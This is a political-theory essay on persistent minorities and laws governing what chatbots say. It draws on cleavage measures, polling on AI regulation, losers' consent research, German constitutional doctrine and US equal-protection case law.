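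The group wants some power over what outsiders hear, so it can't simply claim a right to be left alone. Some of its own members may also think the customs harm them. A woman who left an arranged marriage has as much at stake as the elders who defend the practice. The group can fairly demand that officials hear its evidence, correct errors and explain why they rejected its wording, but not that chatbots leave out the woman's account.

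The fourth group wants stricter safety rules for all chatbots, such as requiring them to refuse help with many laboratory techniques. Its view is reasonable and its members' lives may be at stake, but so may everyone else's, including those of people who think the same techniques will lead to cures. There is no separate topical minority unless the danger falls mainly on particular people, such as those living near the laboratories. If the group's members come from all parts of society and win as often as others on taxes and schools, their defeats on AI look like the result of ordinary disagreement.

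People who keep losing votes for stricter AI rules do want to rule others, but it would be unfair to hold this against them as we do against the segregationists. Having a cautious chatbot of their own wouldn't protect them from a pathogen that somebody else made with a different one. Pettit's test is whether parliament had to weigh that risk and answer their evidence. If it did, they lost a fair argument about a common danger. A right to block any rule they thought too loose would let them decide the matter for everyone, including patients waiting for cures.

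## Do the same people lose every dispute over AI values?

Political scientists call a lasting social division that shapes politics a cleavage. Suppose all of a country's Catholics are poor farmers and all its Protestants are rich townspeople. A Catholic who loses a vote on schools will face the same opponents in a vote on grain prices, because the two cleavages reinforce each other. If both churches had many farmers, the cleavages would be cross-cutting, and some of her opponents on schools would be her allies on grain. Whether laws on AI values add to the defeats of people who already lose other disputes depends largely on whether the divisions over those laws reinforce existing cleavages or cut across them.

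### From Madison to modern parties

James Madison made the classic argument for having many cross-cutting interests in *Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787 defending the proposed US Constitution. He expected every civilised nation to contain landowners, manufacturers, merchants and lenders who wanted different laws. He wrote that no one may be a judge in his own cause, yet legislators constantly decide disputes in which they have a stake. His remedy was a larger republic, because a small society contains so few interests that one of them can easily form a majority and carry out its plans. Madison argued that to "extend the sphere" would bring in a greater variety of interests and make it less likely that any majority would share a motive for oppressing everyone else.

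Size helps less if parties bundle the interests. In 1967 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and the political scientist Stein Rokkan traced Western European parties to four old conflicts: between the capital and outlying regions, state and church, farming and industry, and employers and workers. Parties turned these conflicts into lasting loyalties, and the party systems of the 1960s still largely reflected the conflicts of the 1920s. A country can have all four conflicts but only two camps if the region where people resent the capital is also the devout and rural one.

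New cleavages can replace old ones. Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, measure a cleavage by how far a party over-represents people with a particular social characteristic. They find that education now divides supporters of green and libertarian parties from supporters of traditionalist and nationalist parties in Western Europe. These two groups differ socially far more than centre-left and centre-right supporters do.

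Ten points out that cross-cutting can also fail when one interest matters so much to people that it overrides the rest. A devout community might have members in every occupation and income group and still gain no allies, because its members vote on their faith alone.

### How much do two divisions overlap?

*Rae and Taylor's Measure of Intensity*, an early note in this research, describes the standard theory that reinforcing cleavages make democracies unstable, and notes that scholars had argued about it mostly by intuition. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor tried to fix this in *The analysis of political cleavages* (1970). They considered every possible pair of people in a society, and measured how much two divisions cross-cut by the share of pairs who are on the same side of one division and on opposite sides of the other.

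Suppose a town of 100 people splits 60 to 40 on two questions. If the same 60 people are in the majority both times, any two people who agree on one question also agree on the other, so the score is 0.

If the divisions are independent, 36 people are in the larger group both times, 24 only on the first question, 24 only on the second, and 16 neither time. The 36 and the 16 are consistent, since they always win or always lose, and the other 48 are mixed. A consistent person and a mixed person always agree on exactly one of the two questions, while any other pair agrees on both or neither. So 52 × 48 = 2,496 of the 4,950 pairs agree on exactly one question, which gives a score of about 0.50. In a large population where a share *c* of the people are consistent, the score is 2*c*(1 − *c*), which can't exceed one half.

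If 100 people split 60 to 40 on each of two votes, 40 people lose both when the divisions coincide, but 16 do when they are independent. After a third independent vote, only about six would have lost every time. This is why divisions produce permanent losers when they reinforce each other but almost never when they cut across each other.

The score doesn't count the losers directly, though. It is 0.32 if 50 people win both votes, 30 lose both and 20 win one, but it is also 0.32 if 20 people win both, 80 win one and nobody loses both. Finding a persistent minority therefore also requires counting the people who lose repeatedly. The score also gives every vote the same weight, although a town's residents may disagree strongly about one question and barely care about the other.

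Studies that compare countries often used cruder measures. Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, notes that researchers had only one-dimensional measures of ethnic diversity, such as ethnic fractionalisation, the chance that two random people belong to different ethnic groups. This chance is 0.48 in any large country with a 60/40 ethnic split, whether the smaller group is poor and has its own religion or is spread evenly across classes and religions. Selway built a new dataset covering many countries to capture this difference.

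### Where opinion on AI cuts across party

Party is a good place to look for reinforcing divisions in the United States, because Republicans and Democrats already oppose each other on abortion, guns, taxes and much else. If they also took opposite sides on AI, whichever party was already losing those disputes would lose on AI too.

On general questions about AI, the same people mostly don't lose every time. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports almost no difference in concern between the parties, based on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited by June 2026. Age made little difference either. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) gives 55 percent for people under 30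 and 51 percent for those aged 30 to 49.

Americans also largely agree about the pace of AI development. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-three percent said too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. Women, Democrats and voters under 30 were more likely to prefer caution than men, Republicans and voters over 65, but a majority of every group preferred it.

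Agreement extends to some specific rules. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 79 percent favoured a government test for new AI programs that make decisions that significantly affect people's lives. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 68 percent supported a formal review before companies widely release their most advanced models. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) describes another survey in which regulation was slightly more popular with Republicans.

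The largest gap is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| View | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | Pew Research Center |
| Favour regulating AI | 61% | 56% | Axios |
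| Favour a government test for high-impact AI | 84% | 81% | Program for Public Consultation |
| Favour formal review of the most advanced models | 64% | 76% | Miami Herald |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 80% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 57% | 66% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

A majority in each party wants more AI regulation, despite a 22-point gap between the parties. A vote for stricter rules would defeat some members of both parties but neither party as a bloc. The people most opposed are also spread across party lines: 8 percent of Democrats, 9 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of independents say the government has done too much. They would lose this vote, but their opposition to AI rules does little to predict whom they'll side with on schools or taxes.

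Republicans and Democrats also agree on child safety. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. About 80 percent wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. They also showed respondents hypothetical candidates with randomly assigned parties and AI policies. Both Trump and Harris voters preferred candidates who supported this liability.

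Some of their questions come close to an AI value law. Seventy percent thought companies should be liable if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, but only 43 percent thought so if it gave a student incorrect help. Seventy-six percent wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, but that doesn't show whether people agree on what chatbots should disclose about themselves.

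Broad questions can also hide an old dispute. The government test that 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats support would check for biased decisions, but people who support testing can still split along party lines over what counts as bias. Illinois defines discrimination by its effects, while Trump's purchasing order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that biases answers.

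### Do race and nationality divide people on AI?

Asian Americans have a more positive view of AI than Black, Hispanic or white Americans do. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 30 percent of Asian adults expected AI to be good for society, compared with 18 percent of Hispanic adults and 15 percent of both Black and white adults. (The Asian figures cover only English speakers.) Yet a majority of each group said AI was advancing too quickly, so if Americans voted on slowing it down, Asian Americans would probably not lose as a group.

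The broadest international evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Left-right ideology made no difference, but people who thought AI was risky cared more about safety.

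The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and wasn't statistically significant in China. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international ones. These differences between countries would matter if the countries ever voted together, but they don't divide the citizens of any one country into winners and losers.

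Differences in education and wealth could make the same people lose every dispute. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety first and were more in favour of government control. If views on AI divided European graduates from non-graduates, they would reinforce the education cleavage that Hooghe and Marks describe. So far, though, the two groups differ mainly in how strongly they hold the same preferences.

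The more immediate loser on AI safety may be the majority. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that US policy, with its emphasis on innovation and markets, is badly out of line with what Americans want. Voters who can't get popular safety rules through Congress can complain that it represents them poorly, but they aren't a persistent minority, because most voters agree with them.

### When chatbots enter old arguments

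Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war. Disagreements about what chatbots should say on gender, religion or race are more likely to follow older divisions. Trump's order is an example. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order names critical race theory, "transgenderism" and diversity, equity and inclusion. No legislative majority passed the order, but the parties disagreed about these subjects long before chatbots existed.

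Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes how federal policy reversed when the presidency changed hands. Joe Biden's administration emphasised equity and protection against unlawful discrimination, an approach Trump called toxic. Republicans were losing this argument then and Democrats are losing it now, so neither party is a persistent minority on the question.

People who disagree about abortion may still agree on how a chatbot should discuss it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* with 7,434 Americans recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant stated a position on four of 20 divisive issues, such as abortion, affirmative action and transgender athletes, and rated one AI answer on each of the four without knowing which model wrote it. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each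 side a short paragraph and then acknowledged that reasonable people disagree.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of the balanced answers was 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. One-sided answers scored only slightly higher with the side they favoured, at about 0.75, and below 0.5 with the other side. So a rule that chatbots should present both sides might win support from people who disagree about the policy itself, while a rule requiring one side's answer would divide them much as the policy does.

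This consensus weakened on some issues. Conservatives' approval of the balanced answer on abortion was 26 percent lower than their approval of an answer that took their side, and liberals' approval was 14 percent lower on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to the chatbot including the other side. One participant wrote that there weren't two sides to school vouchers. Such people might well vote against neutrality, and the losers could differ from one subject to the next.

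Stray and colleagues also looked at whether the 20 issues shared one dividing line. The pattern that accounted for most of the variation in people's answers was the split between liberals and conservatives. But opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to that split, and individual participants often gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. This suggests that even on moral and political subjects, cleavages only partly reinforce one another. However, the participants were online volunteers, and the study sorted everyone into two sides per issue, so it couldn't detect a small community whose view fits neither side.

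The pattern is different again for religion and national pride, where people who would permit offensive AI content are in the minority. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) surveyed 33 countries and found that support for free speech became weaker and more divided when statements offended minorities or people's own religion, supported homosexual relationships or insulted the flag. FIRE, an American free speech group, says that in every country fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag. According to Latham, most Americans would let a person insult the flag, but far fewer would let someone do it with AI.

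A majority in any of these countries could therefore vote for chatbots that avoid offending religion, and a religious minority might vote with it, but the two groups could still disagree about what counts as offensive. If a chatbot calmly explains why one faith rejects another's prophet, followers of the first faith may find the explanation accurate while followers of the second find it insulting. The survey's flag question comes closest to national history, and it has a similar weakness, because people who would all protect the flag may disagree bitterly about how chatbots should describe what their country's soldiers did.

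### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

A new issue can become partisan without any natural connection to the old ones. Americans' party loyalties have come to line up with their race, religion and ideology, a process the political scientist Lilliana Mason calls social sorting. She argues that sorted voters are angrier at the other party and more biased against it, even when their views on policy are moderate. They meet fewer people who share their church but not their party, so they have fewer reasons to see a political opponent as an ally on anything. If party leaders take opposite positions on AI, these voters may follow them.

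Trust in institutions already shows signs of this. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2026, while among Democrats it rose from 54 to 74 percent. The most likely explanation is that a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House between the two surveys. Distrust of AI companies was about equal in the two parties in 2024, but by 2026 it was 65 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in the Axios Harris poll on company reputations.

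The parties also disagree about the AI race and about whom to trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults, found that 54 percent of Republicans but only 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported that most Democrats, but only about a third of Republicans, trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively.

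Demand for rules hasn't split in the same way. The Annenberg survey asked the same question about regulation in early 2026 and again that summer. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans. Opposition to new local data centres grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Four months is a short time, and the changes on regulation are within the margin of error, but the results don't suggest that the parties are moving apart. Party currently seems to affect whom Americans trust with AI more than whether they want it controlled. That could still produce partisan votes, since every bill on AI values has to give somebody the power to write or enforce the rules.

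### Who loses more than once?

Polls normally publish results one question at a time, so they don't show whether the same people lose repeatedly. In Toscano and Stone's survey, about 20 percent of people didn't support liability for harm to children, 24 percent didn't support reports of AI layoffs, and 38 percent didn't support leaving states free to regulate AI. If all three became law, these percentages would be consistent with anywhere from zero to 20 percent of people having lost every time.

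Breaking the answers down by party narrows the possibilities only slightly, because members of one party can lose on different questions. Researchers need each person's answers to several questions to calculate Rae and Taylor's score and count the people who lose repeatedly. Even the data from Stray and colleagues cover only four issues per person, and they consist of opinions on policies and ratings of chatbot answers rather than votes on what chatbots should be allowed to say.

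Small communities are the hardest to study. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population would supply about 26 people in a sample the size of Annenberg's, and the margin of error on their answers would be at least plus or minus 19 percentage points. The published results of these AI polls are broken down by party, age and sometimes race, but not by religion. A national poll could therefore show that Republicans and Democrats agree about a chatbot rule but miss a small religious community that opposes it almost unanimously and has also lost every vote on schooling and marriage.

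## When do losers accept a law, and does a chance of winning later matter?

A small religious community that has lost every vote on schooling and marriage may still obey a new law on what chatbots tell its children. Its members might think the vote was fair, expect to win next time, fear the fines or believe that God wants them to obey rulers. Losers' consent is the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept its result. Surveys and experiments can show whether losers accept results, but not whether they should. A persistent minority has the least reason to expect a later win, which people often give as the reason losers should accept defeat.

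### A reason to wait

The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), attributes losers' patience to self-interest. He imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winners govern and take the larger share of what there is to divide. Winners chosen this way have no reason to please voters, but the losers may still accept defeat because they could win the next toss and fighting is dangerous.

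Suppose each term of government produces benefits worth 100, of which the winners take 70 and the losers 30. People value each later term at 80 percent of the one before it, so all the later terms together count four times as much as the present one. If today's losers have a chance *p* of winning each later election, accepting defeat is worth

30 + 4 × (30 + 40*p*) = 150 + 160*p*.

If rebellion would be worth a net 200, losers with an even chance of winning later do better to wait, because waiting is worth 230. Losers with no chance get only 150 from waiting, so they would gain more by fighting. Waiting and fighting are worth the same when the chance is about 31 percent. But if the winners took only 60 and left the losers 40, waiting would be worth 200 even to people who were certain to lose every time. A pure persistent minority is roughly in the position of these permanent losers, so a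 majority can keep the peace by treating it well.

Elections differ from coin tosses because they show how many people are on each side. Przeworski calls voting "flexing muscles" because losers learn from the count what they would face in a fight, and winners learn how much resistance they would meet if they cancelled the next election. He doesn't think voting creates a duty to respect the result, so he would reject Christiano's argument for obedience. He gives losers a prudential reason to comply, which depends on their strength. In this example, a group too weak to get more than 120 from rebellion should accept defeat even if it can never win.

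Some historical evidence fits the theory. Przeworski reports that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and that they were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. National income mattered far more than either. Causation may also run partly the other way, since a party can win two thirds of the seats because democracy is already failing.

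### Majorities that come apart

Losers can sometimes break up the winning side before the next election by offering some of its members a better deal. Suppose three equal groups disagree about who should decide how school chatbots teach ethics.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Churches | Ministry | Parents |
| B | Ministry | Parents | Churches |
| C | Parents | Churches | Ministry |

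Groups A and C prefer the churches to the ministry, A and B prefer the ministry to parents, and B and C prefer parents to the churches. Majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option becomes law, two groups prefer the same alternative. If the churches are in charge, group B can offer to support parents, group C's first choice.

Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, proves that when majority preferences form a cycle, no voter can be a permanent loser, meaning someone on the losing side of every comparison between two options. If there were such a voter, the majority's ranking would be the reverse of hers. Her ranking contains no cycle, so the majority's wouldn't either. The proof doesn't apply to the smaller of two fixed, opposed blocs, because two such blocs produce no cycle.

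Theorists of voting usually treat cycles as a defect, because they make the outcome depend on which options come up for a vote and in what order. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, points out that the cross-cutting disagreements thought to keep democracies stable are essentially the ones that produce cycles. He suggests that unstable decisions may help keep the political system stable, because losers have a reason to stay in politics when no defeat is final.

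Grofman and Uhlaner note that people almost never observe such cycles in practice. This makes the proof less important in practice, but losers can find new allies on separate issues without any cycle, as French speakers in Switzerland sometimes do. The proof also guarantees very little. A group that wins one trivial comparison and loses every important one isn't a permanent loser in Miller's sense, but it would still be a persistent minority.

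A parliament can remove even this chance of winning later by making its law hard to change. If replacing the rule on ethics chatbots required three quarters of the vote, no two of the three groups could replace it, and whichever rule passed first would stay.

### The German right to become the majority

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016) treats the chance of winning later as part of what makes majority rule acceptable. It derived from the constitution's rules on majorities and minorities that people must respect the majority's decisions and that the parliamentary minority must have a "realistic chance of becoming the majority." The court added that the opposition must not depend on the majority's goodwill when it oversees the government. A pure persistent minority depends on the majority's goodwill for much more than oversight.

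The case arose because the two largest political forces had formed a coalition with about 80 percent of the seats. The constitution lets a quarter of the members demand a committee of inquiry or ask the court to review a statute, and the opposition was too small to do either. It asked for special rights for opposition groups. The court refused, because the constitution gives these powers to any members who reach the required number, whatever their party, and special rights would treat members unequally. It also refused to lower the number. The doctrine therefore keeps political competition open, but it doesn't make a weak party more likely to win.

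Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has also applied the principle of equal chances to elections. In 2014 it struck down a rule that denied seats in the European Parliament to German parties with less than 3 percent of the vote. But it had left the 5 percent threshold for the national parliament in place, because that parliament has to support a government continuously, as The Local reported in 2011. A new party with 2 percent of the vote can campaign freely but normally gets no party-list seats there.

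This right gives losers a better reason to obey than Przeworski's account does, because the reason doesn't depend on how much damage they could do. If everyone has a fair chance to change the law, someone who disobeys it takes an advantage that she denies to her opponents. But the argument works best for parties, which can grow by persuading people. It is weaker for language groups, because persuasion can't change someone's first language.

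### What happens to people who lose twice?

The standard work on how losers react is *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson and four colleagues. According to a summary by PRIO, a Norwegian research institute, they used the European Values Study of 1999–2000 to compare 18 older democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. People who had voted for losing parties supported the political system less than winners did. The book also found that a second defeat in a row lowered trust and satisfaction further. However, the surveys didn't follow the same people over time, so for this finding the researchers had to assume that people had kept voting for the same party.

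Anderson and colleagues also argued that electoral rules affect how losers feel. Farrer and Zingher (2018) retested this and found strong support in Western Europe but less consistent support elsewhere. The difference in how losers felt under proportional and majoritarian systems became pronounced only in long-established democracies. A new voting system may therefore take a long time to change how losers feel, even if it immediately changes who gets seats.

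In *When You Win, Nothing Hurts*, Loveless (2020) studied 92 elections in 27 European countries and found that the gap in satisfaction with democracy between winners and losers lasted almost five years. That can be a whole electoral term, so many voters would still be disappointed about one defeat when they suffered the next.

The University of Gothenburg's *Repeated electoral defeats have negative effects on political trust* describes a more direct test of repeated defeat by researchers in Gothenburg and Ghent. They followed Dutch voters through the elections of 2006, 2010 and 2012, using annual surveys of 5,394 to 6,811 people. Losing twice never reduced satisfaction with democracy, but it did reduce trust in political institutions. Trust fell by 2.1 to 7.1 percent of the range over which it changed, compared with people who lost once and then won.

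The loss of trust may be smaller than this suggests. In the comparison behind the 7.1 percent figure, the two groups' trust had already begun to diverge before the second election. The other estimates ranged from 2.1 to 4.5 percent. Trust did not differ consistently between two-time losers and people who had won first and then lost, so the most recent result seems to matter more than the history. This is encouraging for groups that sometimes win, because a victory can restore their trust. But the findings are weak evidence about a group that has lost for thirty years. They also come from the Netherlands, where coalition governments tend to give losers more influence than they would have elsewhere.

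### Disappointed losers and disobedient ones

People can be dissatisfied with democracy and still accept its results. *Winners’ Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using surveys from 35 elections in 30 countries. On a five-point scale, winners were 0.33 points more satisfied with democracy than losers, or 0.19 points after adjusting for the size of the party each person had voted for. Winners also agreed more than losers that the will of the majority should always prevail, even over the rights of minorities, but by only 0.06 points after the same adjustment.

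In the study by Tomic and colleagues, hostility between parties widened the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers. Among people who most disliked their opponents, winners were about half a point more satisfied than losers. The gap was wider in this group mainly because its losers were less satisfied than other losers. The Loop's *Losing the vote, losing the faith* describes a similar drop in satisfaction among polarised losers after the British elections of 2015 and 2019. Hostility did not widen the gap between winners and losers in willingness to let majorities rule, and even the most hostile losers in the Tomic study were about as willing to do so as other losers.

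Voters who win may differ from voters who lose in other ways, so Tomic and colleagues also looked at two cases where the winning side became clear while surveys were under way. In New Zealand in 2017, an unexpected turn in coalition talks changed which voters were on the winning side. In Chile in 2021, Gabriel Boric won a close presidential run-off. In both cases, winning or losing had only small effects on voters' support for democratic principles.

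These results suggest that most losers won't reject a law just because their party lost. But the surveys mainly cover ordinary party supporters, many of whom have won before and expect to win again. The surveys also measure agreement with general principles, and a devout parent who accepts majority rule in a survey may still refuse to let a particular chatbot teach her children.

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, reports many other experiments that vary how a decision is made separately from whether people like the result. Some used invented scenarios and others real decisions. A fair procedure made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the result they wanted mattered much more. Consulting a minority before outvoting it may therefore do less to secure its acceptance than letting it win on something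 it cares about. Acceptance is also a poor test of fairness, since it depends more on whether a decision favours people than on whether it was made fairly.

### Can an AI value law protect itself from repeal?

A law on AI values could be harder to repeal than a speed limit, because voters may form their opinion of the law partly by talking to the chatbots it governs. Suppose a freely elected parliament requires every public chatbot to present one view of marriage as correct and to describe objections to the law as misinformation. A later majority can repeal the law, but to build that majority, the religious minority that opposes it has to persuade people who hear the approved answer every day.

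Chatbots can change political opinions. Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

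Some of this effect lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original change in their opinions remained. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, though persuasive models also made more inaccurate statements.

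The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade. A chatbot that merely gives an approved answer would probably change fewer minds in one conversation, but people might use it for years. More importantly, rival persuaders can normally answer each other. If the law makes every chatbot take the same side, the law's opponents can't respond with a chatbot of their own. In the earlier calculation, if the losers' chance of winning fell from 40 to 25 percent, the value of waiting would fall from 214 to 190, below the 200 they could get from rebellion. Nobody knows whether a real AI law would have an effect that large.

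A principle of German constitutional law applies directly to this danger. APuZ's *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur Parteienfinanzierung* (1966) documents a judgment from that year on party funding, in which the Constitutional Court held that political opinion must form freely among the people and pass from them to the state, not the reverse. The court therefore rejected general subsidies for political parties, though it has since allowed broader funding. If the state could threaten that process by paying for parties' ordinary work, it seems a much clearer threat for the state to write the political answers that millions of people receive.

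The AI value laws that most endanger a minority's chance of winning later are those governing what chatbots may say about the law itself, the groups that oppose it or the elections in which voters could reverse it. By contrast, opponents of a rule against explaining how to make nerve agents can still argue for its repeal, and can use a chatbot to help them. A rule requiring chatbots to present both sides of a dispute might even help a minority, because people who would never attend its meetings would hear its case.

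### What would remain after repeal?

Repealing a law ends a legal duty immediately, but it doesn't retrain the models already in use. A school might keep an old chatbot for years because it can't afford a new one. Companies can sometimes remove imposed values quite cheaply, though. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, avoided many subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The American company Perplexity identified about 300 of these subjects, trained the model further on some 40,000 prompts, and in February released a version that discussed them. The original restrictions came from a government that was not freely elected, but the technical task would be similar after a democratic repeal.

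Values are harder to remove if nobody knows where they have spread. Developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce only lists of numbers. After they trained a second model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. This worked only when both models had the same or a very similar starting point, so a developer who began with a different model would avoid the effect. A repealed law's political values might survive in this way, but the experiment doesn't show that they would.

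Depending on the approved systems may hinder the losers more than anything left inside a model. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media was good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side argued for that side more often than people without the assistant, and their own opinions moved towards it. Campaigners who use an approved chatbot to draft leaflets against the law could weaken their own case without noticing. Officials who use one to summarise letters from the public could give the minority's objections too little attention.

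The losers' prospects therefore depend partly on whether they can use other AI models. Trump's purchasing order, which no legislature passed, leaves other models available. A parliament could also give its law on AI values an expiry date, like the one in the order's guidance, so that the majority would have to defend the law again. An expiry date would help the losers most if chatbots could explain the case against renewal before the vote.

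### Groups that can never become the majority

A group with 2 percent of the population has no realistic chance of becoming the majority under any voting rule, however freely it can argue, but it may still join one. If two large parties each hold 49 percent of the seats and the group's party holds the rest, both have a reason to seek its support. But if one party holds 55 percent, or if a deal would drive away other voters, as in Guinier's polarised districts, the group's 2 percent gives it no bargaining power.

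Special rules don't fully solve this. Germany exempts parties of recognised national minorities from the 5 percent threshold, and the party of the Danish minority won a seat in 2021 with about 0.1 percent of the national vote. The seat is valuable because its holder can speak in debates and try to persuade other members. But one seat out of more than 700 didn't give the Danish minority a realistic chance of governing Germany, so it would have made no sense to tell its members to wait their turn.

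Even for larger groups, victory may come too late. A community that expects to win in twenty years can then make school chatbots describe its faith in its own terms again, but its present pupils will have grown up by then, and nobody can redo their schooling. The chance of winning later is, by contrast, a good reason to tolerate a bad tax, since a new parliament can lower it and even refund some of the money.

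Whether a group accepts its defeat also tells us little about whether the defeat is fair. The Trump supporters who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 belonged to a side that had won the presidency in 2016 and would win it again in 2024. A community whose religion teaches obedience, on the other hand, might follow every AI law without protest, even one that led AI systems to teach its children to despise the community. A survey would record a high level of losers' consent there. A majority that took such silence as proof of fair treatment would reward groups that threaten trouble and ignore the rest.

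## Which groups do AI value laws put most at risk?

American judges have argued for almost ninety years about which groups can't protect themselves through ordinary politics. Their answers, and the objections to them, help identify the groups that a law on AI values would put most at risk.

### A footnote in a case about milk

The argument began with *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping filled milk, a cheap mixture of skimmed milk and vegetable oil, between states. The Court had recently stopped striking down economic regulation and now presumed such laws constitutional. In the fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone suggested that judges might trust a law less if it conflicted with a specific constitutional right, restricted political activity such as voting and publishing, or targeted a religious, national or racial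 minority. He wrote that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might block the political processes that normally protect minorities. Discrete minorities are easy for outsiders to recognise, and insular ones live largely among themselves.

The footnote initially had the support of only four of the nine justices. Strauss records in *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?* that two took no part in the case and three others didn't join that part of the opinion.

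In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the law professor John Hart Ely built a theory on the footnote. He argued that judges, who seem to defy democracy when they overrule elected legislators, should leave policy to politicians but repair failures of representation. Representation fails when people in power block the ways voters could remove them, or when prejudice stops legislators from giving a minority the consideration they give everyone else. Ely thought that legislators who divide the world into "we" and "they" exaggerate the dangers "they" pose and overlook what the two groups share.

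Segregation is the clearest case. If a state keeps Black citizens from voting and elects an all-white legislature that passes segregation laws, a court that strikes those laws down can say that a fairly elected legislature would never have passed them. Christiano would agree that the vote had no authority, but under his argument about persistent minorities, only the minority may be free of the duty to obey, whereas the court's ruling ends the laws for everyone.

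### Who gets closer protection?

Most laws treat some people differently from others. American courts normally accept this if the difference is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. The Congressional Research Service lists income and disability among the categories that get only this lenient review. A law that classifies people by sex must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to be substantially related to an important aim. Classifications by race face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

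Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) summarised the test for adding another group. Courts ask whether the group's members share obvious, immutable or distinguishing characteristics, whether they have historically suffered discrimination, and whether they are a minority or politically powerless. The Court has refused to add people with mental disabilities, the elderly and the poor. As far as Barrett could tell, it has never accepted a new group under this test.

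### Do hidden and scattered groups do worse?

The law professor Bruce Ackerman thought the footnote pointed judges towards the wrong groups. In *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985), he set aside people who can't vote or speak freely, since their claim to protection is obvious, and argued that being discrete and insular usually helps minorities that take a full part in politics.

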